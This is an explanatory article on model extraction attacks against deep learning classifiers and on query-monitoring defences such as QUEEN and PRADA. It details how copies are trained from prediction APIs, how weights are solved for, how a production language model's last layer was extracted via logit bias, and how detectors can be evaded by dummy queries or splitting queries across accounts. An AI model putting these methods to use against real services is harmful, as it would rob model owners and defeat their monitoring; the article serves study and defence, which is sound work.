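# Model extraction attacks on deep learning models and query-unlearning defences such as QUEEN

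## What model extraction is

Model extraction is an attack in which someone copies a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and training a second model on the answers. The attacker needs only an ordinary customer account, not access to the model's files. This makes the attack hard to prevent, because the attacker collects the same answers the owner sells. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence for image classifiers that disrupts the second model's training by falsifying some answers, depending on how much a user's queries have already revealed.

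### Classifiers, confidence vectors and training

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into animal species. Many owners keep the classifier on a server and charge for each query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated extraction against commercial services, using models from the researchers' own accounts as stand-ins for victims' models. Google's minimum price was then $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so 45,000 answers would have cost $22.50.

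For each input, the classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. This gives the confidence vector, which contains one probability per class and sums to 1. The class with the highest probability is the top label. For example, if the classes are wolf, dog and cat, and the victim model (the one under attack) returns v = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) for a photograph, the top label is wolf. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML services that Tramèr and colleagues examined all returned such confidence values alongside the label.

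Now let the attacker's own model, the copy, return p = (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) for the same photograph. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

H(v, p) = −Σ vₖ log pₖ,

where the sum runs over the classes k. With natural logarithms it comes to 0.951 here. Gradient descent reduces the loss by computing the direction in which it rises fastest (the gradient) and moving a small step the other way. For cross-entropy after softmax the gradient at the logits is simply p − v, in this case (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15). A step of size 1 against it raises the wolf logit by 0.30 and lowers the other two by 0.15 each. The copy's answer becomes roughly (0.51, 0.33, 0.16) and the loss falls to 0.841. It can fall no further than 0.746, the value at which p equals v.

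A real network computes its logits from its weights, so training adjusts the weights rather than the logits directly. It passes the difference p − v backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change, averages over a batch of inputs, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each step is still calculated from p − v, so whoever controls v controls the direction of the step.

### Distillation, with and without permission

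Training one model on another's outputs is a standard and legitimate technique. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named it distillation and used it to compress large models into small ones. They argued that much of the value of the larger model's outputs lies in the probabilities it gives to the wrong classes. For example, a large model that sees a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the smaller model can learn something from that ratio about how the larger one generalises. In the example above, the label "wolf" alone would give the target (1, 0, 0), which would push the dog score down harder than the cat score. The full vector also shows that the animal looks rather like a dog.

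In their experiments on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller one trained in the ordinary way, without regularisation, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs. In another experiment, they removed every example of the digit 3 from the images used for distillation. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after they corrected one number, its built-in bias against that class. They chose the correction to optimise test performance, so the figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. The small network had learned most of what it needed about threes from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

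Hinton and colleagues softened the probabilities by dividing the logits by a temperature T, a number above 1, before applying softmax. An attacker who receives only probabilities can get the same effect by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. With T = 2, the victim's probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) become about (0.54, 0.32, 0.14), so the less likely classes count for more in training.

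Extraction by training is this procedure without the owner's permission. The attacker gathers unlabelled images, gets labels for them from the victim, and trains a model on the results by gradient descent. Unlike someone with permission, the attacker has to pay for each answer, has no access to the victim's training data, and may receive answers the owner has tampered with.

### Accuracy, agreement and functional equivalence

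*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three extraction goals that earlier work had tended to conflate. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy's top label is correct. Agreement, which most of the literature calls fidelity, is the share on which the copy and the victim give the same top label, right or wrong. Functional equivalence requires the same output on every possible input, including inputs no customer would send.

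A copy's accuracy and its agreement with the victim usually rise together, but not always. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked a victim that was 91.76% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One of their copies used SimpleNet, a fairly small network with the same architecture as the victim. Another used ResNet-18, also a common design, pretrained on a large public image collection.

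| | ResNet-18 copy, 10,000 queries | SimpleNet copy, 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.05% | 90.27% |
| Agreement with the victim | 89.95% | 90.61% |
| Share of the victim's mistakes repeated | 29.6% | 43.6% |

The ResNet-18 copy is more accurate than the victim and yet agrees with it less than the weaker copy does. The counts show why. Of the 10,000 test images the victim got 824 wrong, and the ResNet-18 copy got 454 of those right. Each of the 454 adds to its accuracy and subtracts from its agreement. Whether it is the better copy depends on what the attacker wants it for. (The two had different query budgets, meaning the number of inputs an attacker can afford to send. With 45,000 queries the ResNet-18 copy came out ahead on both measures.)

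The same thing happens in authorised distillation. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) pointed out that when student and teacher have the same architecture, the student can beat its teacher only by failing to match it. They also warned that two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs even if neither copied the other, because both are right on at least that many. High agreement between two good classifiers is therefore weak evidence of copying. To isolate the effect of copying, they compared a student's agreement with its own teacher against the agreement of a second student that had learned from an unrelated teacher.

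Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's exact training set of small clothing images, and agreement on test images peaked at 93.7%. Even a copy that started from the same initial weights and saw the data in the same order did not match the victim fully, because graphics processors introduce some randomness. Agreement can be higher in other setups. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 96.84% against a victim with 97.14% accuracy. They found that agreement tends to rise with the victim's accuracy, since copies reproduce correct answers far more reliably than mistakes. Agreement also depends heavily on the test inputs. In the clothing experiment, copies with independent randomness agreed with the victim on 93.4% of test images but on only 60.2% of random noise inputs.

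As the last figure shows, a good copy can be far from functionally equivalent to the victim. Functional equivalence generally requires a different kind of attack that solves for the weights directly, which Jagielski and colleagues managed for networks with a single hidden layer and very precise outputs. Even then, the attacker can't determine the victim's actual weights from queries. In ReLU networks, a common type, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Equivalence is also hard to check, so *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) uses a numerical tolerance instead of strict equality, and the exact solver it considers for the check is practical only for small networks. For the deep image classifiers that QUEEN protects, accuracy and agreement are the relevant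 measures.

Extraction is easily confused with three other attacks. An attacker who breaks in and steals the weight files gets the model itself, whereas extraction produces an imitation. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the victim model's training data. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct that training data from the model.

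### Who knows what

In security research, a threat model specifies in advance what each side can see and do. Chen and colleagues use a typical one. The attacker can send any input, read the full confidence vector the victim returns, collect public images, and choose any architecture and training method for the copy. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture or weights and has none of its training samples. The public images may resemble the victim's training data or be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike it. For a victim that reads handwritten digits, other handwriting would be similar and CIFAR-10 photographs would be out-of-distribution. The attacker in the table above was stronger in one respect, because it queried the victim with images from CIFAR-10 itself, and weaker in another, because the victim returned only top labels.

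The defender has complete access to the victim and its training data and may store and analyse every query, but cannot see the copy, its architecture or the attack method. A defence such as QUEEN needs p to push the copy's training in the wrong direction, but the defender doesn't have p and must estimate it.

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which defence is running, a sensible precaution because defences appear in published papers. They also assume that customers want the whole confidence vector, for instance to use in a later computation. If customers need only the top label, the owner can return only that, though Tramèr and colleagues showed that this slows extraction without stopping it. It also leaves little room for defences that falsify outputs, since they can alter only the label.

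### Why owners care, and what they can do

The first reason is money. Collecting data, finding a good design and training the model are expensive. Jagielski and colleagues cited a single training run that needed $61,000 of hardware, a modest sum by later standards. An owner who hopes to recover such costs through query fees loses revenue if a customer can pay for a few thousand answers, use them to copy the model, and then stop paying or open a cheaper rival service. For this purpose the attacker needs an accurate copy, and one that corrects the victim's mistakes is even better.

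The other reason to copy a model is to prepare further attacks. A copy can make membership inference and model inversion easier. An attacker can also use the copy's weights to look for adversarial examples (inputs with small alterations that cause a misclassification) and try them on the victim, which might be a spam filter or a malware detector. An adversarial example is useful only if the victim makes the same error as the copy, so the attacker wants the two models to agree. High agreement on ordinary images does not guarantee shared errors on altered ones. When Oliynyk and colleagues built adversarial examples on some of their copies, between 0% and 16% of them also worked on the victim. They suspect that their alterations were too slight and that a stronger method would have done better.

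Some defences, such as watermarks and fingerprints, act after a model has been copied, by helping its owner prove ownership. To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give prearranged answers to a secret set of trigger inputs. If a suspect model gives the same odd answers, it probably learned them from the victim. To fingerprint a model, the owner leaves its training unchanged and searches for unusual inputs on which the victim and any copy of it should give the same output. Both methods rely on unusual inputs because, as Stanton and colleagues noted, models that competitors built honestly also agree with the victim on ordinary ones.

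Methods for proving ownership are useful, but they "can only serve as evidence", as Oliynyk and colleagues write. By the time the owner finds a suspect model, the attacker may have profited from it for months. An attacker who keeps the copy private, or uses it only to prepare other attacks, may never give the owner anything to test.

Active defences work while the queries are still arriving. Some watch for suspicious patterns, some falsify the answers, and some slow down each further query. Researchers draw the boundary differently. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) groups monitoring with watermarking as a reactive method, because detecting an attack does not in itself prevent one. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates detection, ownership verification and prevention, and adds a class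 for combinations. QUEEN is such a combination, since it scores queries as they come in and uses the scores to decide how to falsify the answers. Owners who use active defences have to act on suspicion, because they have only the queries to go on, and a wrong guess gives a paying customer worse answers.

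## How attackers train a copy from a model's answers

Because an attacker can send only a limited number of queries, most attacks choose inputs in a loop. The attacker sends a batch of inputs, trains the copy on all the answers collected so far, and uses the copy to pick the next batch. Tramèr and colleagues tested an early version called adaptive retraining. With a budget of m queries and r rounds, the attacker first sends m/r random inputs and trains a copy. In each later round, the attacker sends the m/r inputs about which the current copy is least certain, then retrains it. Against simple two-class models that returned only labels, this method used an average of 827 queries to produce a copy that matched the victim on over 99% of tested inputs.

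Some attackers go through the loop only once, sending a large set of images and training on the answers. The training step varies little between attacks, since it is nearly always distillation on the victim's answers. The attacks differ mainly in where the inputs come from, which determines how much the attack costs and what the defender sees.

### Public photographs

The easiest source of inputs is photographs already on the internet. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested whether randomly chosen ones would work. They trained four ResNet-34 networks as victims, to recognise everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of diabetic eye disease respectively. Their attacker did not know the victims' architecture or training data, or even what the output classes meant. It sent each victim 60,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs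 in 1,000 categories, and trained a copy on the images and the confidence vectors the victim returned.

| Victim's task | Share of its classes also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, random images | Copy's accuracy, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
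| 5 stages of eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

With random images, the copies kept between 82% and 96% of their victims' accuracy. The most surprising result was for the eye-disease model, whose copy scored 47.7% after training on photographs of things like dogs and furniture, each paired with the victim's prediction of the disease stage. No ImageNet category corresponds to any of the five stages, and guessing would score 20% because the test set had equal numbers of each. Replacing ImageNet with another large public collection changed the share of the victim's accuracy that the copies kept by at most four percentage points.

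The victim model's answers for irrelevant photographs make no sense as labels, but they are still outputs of the function the attacker wants to imitate. Their confidence vectors carry some information about how the model responds to shapes and textures in general. Similarly, in a distillation experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a small network learned to recognise the digit 3 without seeing any examples of it.

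Both the copies and the victims began from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so some of a copy's skill came from pretraining and not from the victim. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examined the attack and noted that it assumes a service that always returns the complete confidence vector and an attacker with a publicly available pretrained network to build on. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), follow-up tests found that the attack worked well across different architectures as long as both models were pretrained. This condition is easy to meet in practice, since pretrained networks are free to download and many model owners start from one too.

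Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing the images adaptively, and the table's last column shows the results. Their program kept a preference score for each ImageNet category, drew categories in proportion to the softmax of the scores, and sent the victim images from those categories. After each answer it calculated a reward, and if the reward was above the recent average, it raised that category's score and lowered the others. One reward was the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, on the theory that a victim's predictions are most confident for the kind of image it was built for. Other rewards favoured variety among the predicted classes, or images on which the copy's predictions still differed from the victim's.

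Adaptive selection helped most when the pool of 2.2 million images included the victims' own training data, which a real attacker rarely has. With that pool, the copy of the bird classifier needed 10,000 queries to match what random selection achieved with 60,000. Without the victims' data, the gains were mostly small. The largest was on birds, where the copy reached 57% accuracy 1.5 times as fast. For the eye-disease victim, adaptive selection from ImageNet did worse than random selection. That victim gave confident answers to every image, so a reward based on confidence barely distinguished one image from another.

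To test the attack outside the laboratory, they copied a commercial service that reports facial characteristics. Here they knew what the outputs meant, and they sent only pictures of faces because the service returned nothing for other images. With $30 of queries, they obtained copies that performed 76% to 82% as well as the service. They had no access to the service's test data, so they built test sets from its answers and screened them by hand, which means the figure partly measures how closely the copies agreed with the service.

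Knockoff Nets is an old attack, but researchers still use it as a standard test. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses it for one of its two extraction methods. Because the attack uses random public photographs, a defence that fails against it would also fail against an attacker with almost no skill.

### Asking about what the copy doesn't know

Random selection wastes money on images whose answers the copy could already predict. A standard remedy in machine learning is active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled. A human expert normally does the labelling, but Oliynyk and colleagues note in their survey that in extraction the victim model does it.

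*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) combined active learning with public data. The attacker starts with a large collection of unlabelled images, sends a small part of it to the victim and trains a first copy on the answers. The attacker then runs the copy on the remaining images, which requires no queries to the victim, and a selection rule uses the copy's outputs to pick the next batch to send.

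A common rule is to pick the images on which the copy's confidence vector has the highest entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Suppose the copy returns (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) for one photograph and (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) for another. With natural logarithms, the entropies are 1.05 and 0.23. The attacker pays for an answer to the first photograph, where the copy can't separate two classes, and skips the second. This rule can fill a batch with near-duplicates that all confuse the copy for the same reason, so attackers may combine it with a rule that favours images unlike those already sent.

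Pal and colleagues extracted image and text classifiers by sending as few as 10% to 30% of the samples in their public datasets. Adversarial examples built on their copies also fooled the victim models more often than those from earlier attacks, and PRADA, a leading detector at the time, did not detect the queries. The failed detection is a warning for defenders because the attacker's inputs were ordinary public samples, unusual only in their selection and order.

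Orekondy and colleagues had found that rewarding uncertainty worked badly, but they measured the victim's uncertainty, while the other attack measures the copy's. The victim may be unsure about an image because the image has nothing to do with its task, whereas the copy's uncertainty reveals a gap in what it has learned. The best image to buy an answer for is probably one on which the copy is unsure and the victim is confident, but the attacker learns whether the victim is confident only after paying.

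### Inputs grown from a few seed images

Some attackers make their own inputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted a copy on which to build adversarial examples, and assumed an attacker who sees only the victim's labels and has only a handful of suitable images. Their method is known as Jacobian-based data augmentation, or JBDA. (The Jacobian is the table of slopes that records how each output of a network changes with each input number.)

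The attacker gets labels for the seed images and trains a first copy. For each image x, the attacker then calculates how the copy's score for the victim's label changes with each pixel, and makes a new image

x′ = x + λ · sign(slope),

where λ is a small step size. If the score rises with a pixel's brightness, the pixel becomes slightly brighter, and if it falls, slightly darker. The new image looks almost the same to a person, but it lies in the direction in which the copy's score is most sensitive, where an error in the copy is likely to matter. The attacker sends the new images to the victim, adds the answers to the training set and repeats. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds.

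In a test, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples that the attackers had built on their copy. A later variant, JBDA-TR, chooses another class at random for each image and moves the image towards it. This spreads the images towards several class boundaries, whereas plain JBDA follows a single direction from each seed.

The method is a weak way to get an accurate copy. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that such attacks aim to approximate the victim's decision boundaries (the surfaces in input space where the top label changes). It also reports that the resulting copies classify ordinary images much less accurately than copies made by other attacks. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) adds that JBDA has succeeded only on small datasets. Both limits are understandable, since after six rounds the attacker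 has 6,400 images but only 100 different subjects, and small changes to a picture of one dog reveal little about other breeds. The seed images should also resemble the victim's training data, and an attacker may have no such images.

### Generated inputs, with no data at all

An attacker who has no images can train a second network, called a generator, to produce them. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the attacker trains it to find images on which the copy and the victim disagree. The copy meanwhile trains to remove the disagreement. If G(z) is the image made from random numbers z, and D measures the distance between two answers, then the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

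min over the copy, max over the generator, of the average of D(victim(G(z)), copy(G(z))).

As the copy improves on one kind of image, the generator moves to another. The images usually look like noise or abstract patterns, because the generator isn't trained to make them realistic.

To train the generator by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes when each pixel changes. The attacker can easily calculate the copy's contribution because it has the copy's weights. It has to estimate the victim's slopes by sending an image, sending it again with a tiny change, and dividing the difference between the answers by the size of the change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Measuring every slope would take 3,072 extra queries per image, so attackers test changes in a few random directions and accept a noisy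 estimate.

Two papers from 2021 developed this approach. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Maini and colleagues) reached 99% of the victim's accuracy on photographs of house numbers with 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi) reported copies with 90% to 99% of their victims' accuracy. Like most of the literature, *DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) reports that these attacks succeed in most cases without public data, but need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands.

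Orekondy and colleagues gave the going rate for image services as $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, 60,000 queries cost $60 to $120 and 20 million cost $20,000 to $40,000. The larger sum might still be less than the cost of training the victim, but few attackers have reason to spend it when random photographs worked tolerably well even on an eye-disease classifier. A customer who sends 20 million abstract patterns is also fairly easy to notice. Data-free extraction matters mainly because it shows that withholding the training data, or working in a field with no public images, doesn't by itself protect a model.

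### Why the full vector is worth more than the label

Nearly all of these attacks work better if the victim returns its whole confidence vector. In the earlier wolf example, the victim's full vector of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) gave the copy the gradient (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15). The label alone would give (−0.60, 0.40, 0.20), which has roughly the right direction but is too large and splits the reduction wrongly between dog and cat. Repeated training on the same photograph with only the label would push the copy's wolf probability past 0.70 and towards 1.

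The vector also shows how close the input is to a boundary. The difference between the victim's wolf and dog logits is log(0.70/0.25), or 1.03, and the boundary between the two classes is where that difference is zero. An attacker who sees only the label learns only that the difference is positive. To find the boundary using labels, the attacker can take one image labelled wolf and another labelled dog, query a blend halfway between them, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. Ten such queries locate one point on the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

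Orekondy and colleagues measured how a copy's accuracy changes when the model's owner reduces the information in each answer. The victim model was the object classifier with 256 classes, and the figures compare each copy's accuracy with that of a copy trained on full output vectors.

| What the victim returns | Copy's accuracy relative to full vectors |
|---|---|
| Top label only | 76–84% |
| Two highest probabilities | 91% |
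| Five highest probabilities | 96% |
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 99% |

Rounding is therefore nearly useless as a defence against this kind of training. Returning only the label makes the copy less accurate, but it keeps roughly four-fifths of its accuracy. So if a defence falsifies the probabilities but leaves the top label unchanged, an attacker who suspects tampering can discard the probabilities and train on the labels.

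Hiding the probabilities and returning only labels also weakens an attack much less when the attacker's images are well chosen. Top labels alone were enough in *Attackers Can Do Better*, where the attacker's images came from the same dataset as the victim's. When an image clearly shows a member of one of the victim's classes, the label contains most of what the attacker needs. For an unrelated photograph, the label is close to arbitrary, and the useful information is in the rest of the probability vector.

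### Solving for the weights

For some models the attacker can skip the training and calculate the weights. Logistic regression, a simple two-class model, is the clearest case. It multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the total into a probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Given the probability f, an attacker can recover the total as log(f / (1 − f)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. Since there are d weights and one constant, d + 1 suitable queries determine them all.

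Take a victim with two inputs and hidden values w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5. The attacker sends three inputs:

| Input | Victim's probability | log(f / (1 − f)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.50 | β = 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.50 | w₁ + β = 2.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | w₂ + β = −0.50 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker now has the model and never needs to pay for another answer. If the victim rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the same arithmetic would give w₁ = 1.95, w₂ = −0.98 and β = 0.49. These approximate values would still produce the same top label on almost every input.

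When Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on a range of two-class models, it took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the victim on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices, each copy would have cost under ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of weights, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to extract than one of the same size trained on a thousand.

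With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker solves them numerically by minimising a loss. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a ten-class digit classifier of this kind from Amazon's service with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for seven cents. They then applied the method to a small neural network with one hidden layer and 2,225 unknown weights. With 11,125 queries, five for each unknown, the copy agreed with the victim on 99.96% of test inputs. For a network like this, the attacker solves the equations by running gradient descent on the victim's answers, as in the learning attacks, and may find weights that fit those answers without matching the victim exactly.

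These attacks depend heavily on the probabilities a victim model returns. When the victims returned only labels, an older method that searches for points on the decision boundary needed about 2,050 queries on average for the two-class models, 50 times as many as the attacks that used probabilities. For the multi-class models it needed about 26,000 on average, roughly 100 times as many. An attacker can still make that many queries, so an owner can't rely on withholding probabilities alone.

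### Finding a network's kinks

Deeper networks have too many weights and too complicated a structure for this direct approach, but attackers can use a different method on those built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's logits change linearly with the input until a neuron switches between zero and positive, at which point their slope changes abruptly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) uses these changes in slope to recover the weights.

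A network with a single neuron, whose output is 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), shows the principle. The slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are (0, 0) on one side of the kink and (6, −3) on the other. The change, (6, −3), is proportional to the neuron's incoming weights, so these are in the ratio 2 to −1. The position of the kink fixes the constant, because the neuron's total is zero there. With weights of 2 and −1, a kink at the point (0.5, 0) means the constant is −1. As with any ReLU network, the attacker can recover these weights only up to rescaling.

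In a real network many neurons are active at once, but usually only one switches at each kink, so subtracting the slopes on one side from those on the other cancels out the rest. The attacker searches along lines through the input space for kinks and works out one neuron from each. The attacker must also determine on which side of the kink each neuron is active. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate what the second layer receives and repeat the process there.

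The paper reports recovering a digit classifier with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy and the victim differed by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The attacker needs outputs with many decimal places to measure slopes that precisely, so rounding the outputs seriously hinders this attack, though it has little effect on an attacker who trains a copy.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can recover a ReLU network's weights from labels alone. Returning only labels had seemed for a few years to prevent such attacks, since a label has no slope. The boundary between two classes in a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker uses labels to trace the boundary and infers the weights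 from the angles of the bends. The attack recovered nearly a million weights from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. The previous label-only attack had worked on networks of at most four neurons, and its running time grew exponentially.

That is a large advance, but it doesn't yet threaten the models QUEEN protects the way training a copy does. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights and a more complicated layout than the networks in these experiments.

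### The last layer of a language model

Exact recovery has also worked on commercial language models, but only for one layer. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies that vector by a matrix to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may hold tens of thousands of tokens, while h is often only a few thousand, and an attacker can use this difference to work out h.

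In a model with four tokens and h = 2, three different prompts might produce the logits (1, 2, 4, −1), (3, 1, 7, 2) and (2, −1, 3, 3). The third list is the second minus the first. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, because the last layer computes each list from two hidden numbers. To find h in a real model, the attacker collects lists of logits until each new one is a combination of earlier ones, then counts the lists that were not. The same lists reveal the last layer's matrix, up to a linear transformation of the hidden numbers that cannot be detected from the logits.

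Commercial services did not return full lists of logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Some of these services also let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose, in order to encourage or ban particular words. An attacker could reconstruct the full list by using the bias to move different tokens into the returned group, then correcting for the bias.

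In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the complete last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They confirmed that the models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its full last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The attack recovered one layer of Ada and Babbage precisely but didn't produce a working copy of either, since all the layers that process the text remained unknown. To imitate what a language model can do, an attacker still has to train on its answers, as in distillation.

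OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. One remedy Carlini and colleagues discussed was to stop customers from using the bias setting and the log-probabilities in the same query. This blocks the cheap reconstruction without falsifying any answer, but it also prevents developers from combining the two for legitimate purposes.

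## How defenders tell suspicious queries from ordinary ones

Training a copy usually takes thousands of queries, and the defender can examine each one as it arrives. The defender can judge a single query by how closely the input resembles the victim's training data, a sequence of queries by how the inputs relate to one another, or an account by everything its holder has sent. QUEEN, designed by Chen and colleagues, combines a score for each query with a running total for each user.

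Judging each query by itself and judging an account's queries as a sequence can give different results for the same traffic. For example, an honest customer of a model that recognises road signs might send thirty photographs of one sign from a car driving towards it. Each photograph is ordinary, but the sequence looks suspicious because the images are nearly identical. A thief might instead send thirty random photographs from the internet, none of which shows a sign. Each is suspicious by itself, but the sequence looks ordinary because the images are all different. If the thief sends each photograph from a different account, no account has enough history to judge, but each photograph is still suspicious by itself.

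### Distances between successive inputs

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector that analyses sequences of queries. It relies on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The researchers expected the distances between an honest client's inputs to do the same.

Inputs that an attacker computes tend to break this pattern. JBDA, the attack that grows new images from a few seeds, changes every pixel by the same amount, λ. A digit image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so with λ = 0.1 the distance between each new image and its source is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, unless some pixels are already at the limits of brightness. The distances therefore cluster around a few values.

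PRADA looks for such pile-ups in four steps:

1. When a client sends an input, the detector measures its Euclidean distance to the client's stored inputs with the same top label, and records the smallest.
2. It stores the new input only if that distance exceeds a threshold for the class, which keeps near-duplicates out of memory. The threshold is the average of the distances recorded for stored inputs, minus one standard deviation.
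3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops those over three standard deviations from the average and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W on the rest. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances are far from a normal distribution.
4. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold δ, which the owner chooses.

Juuti and colleagues tested this with three attacks on a digit classifier and a road-sign classifier. One attack sent 5,000 random inputs and then searched near the copy's decision boundaries. The others were JBDA and a variant of it with random target classes and steps about 2.5 times as large. The last three columns give the number of queries each attacker sent before triggering the alarm.

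| Victim and threshold | False alarms | Random inputs, then boundary search | JBDA | JBDA variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 |
| Road signs, δ = 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed |
| Road signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed |
| Road signs, δ = 0.94 | 0.1%, without driving sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from natural or random inputs to computed ones. Both JBDA attacks began with about 100 natural images against the digit classifier and 430 against the road-sign classifier, so the attackers had gained little from their computed images by the time the detector caught them.

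PRADA's results depend heavily on δ. The missed attack used large steps, and the distances between its computed images happened to match those between natural photographs of signs. Raising δ to 0.94 exposed the attack but also caused many false alarms on simulated driving sequences, each with 30 pictures of one sign taken at decreasing distances. The 0.1% in the table excludes those sequences. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA perhaps can't be deployed reliably in every setting.

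The false-alarm rates also look lower than what an account holder would experience. The researchers split each simulated client's 6,000 queries into 120 chunks of 50 and measured the share of chunks that raised an alarm. If alarms occurred independently at 0.6% per chunk, about half of clients would trigger at least one. In practice, alarms probably cluster on a few clients with unusual habits, but we can't tell how many from the chunk rate.

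Hooda and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rates of detectors that keep a query history, and related them to false alarms. They studied attackers looking for adversarial examples, so the limits don't apply directly to extraction. Detecting extraction involves a similar trade-off, though, because in both cases the defender must decide how much regularity an honest history may contain.

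An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries to make the distances between queries look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack uses. A JBDA attack of 1,600 queries on the digit classifier would need 14,274 dummies. They calculated which distances the attacker would need but didn't produce the images, and several simple ways of making suitable images failed, so evading PRADA may be harder than they estimated.

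An easier way to evade PRADA is to open more accounts. PRADA doesn't test a client until it has more than 100 distances between that client's queries, so an attacker with 1,600 queries could avoid the test by splitting them evenly across 16 accounts. An attacker who sends ordinary photographs may not need to disguise the queries. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, which shares several researchers with PRADA, acknowledges that PRADA was not designed to detect Knockoff Nets, an attack that uses random public photographs.

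### Judging each input separately

Detectors that judge each query on its own need no query history, so attackers can't evade them by spreading queries over many accounts. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) treats an input as out-of-distribution if the victim model's highest probability for it is below a threshold, because a classifier tends to be more confident about inputs like those it learned from. With a threshold of 0.6, the defender would accept the wolf photograph that received (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) but flag an image that received (0.40, 0.40, 0.20).

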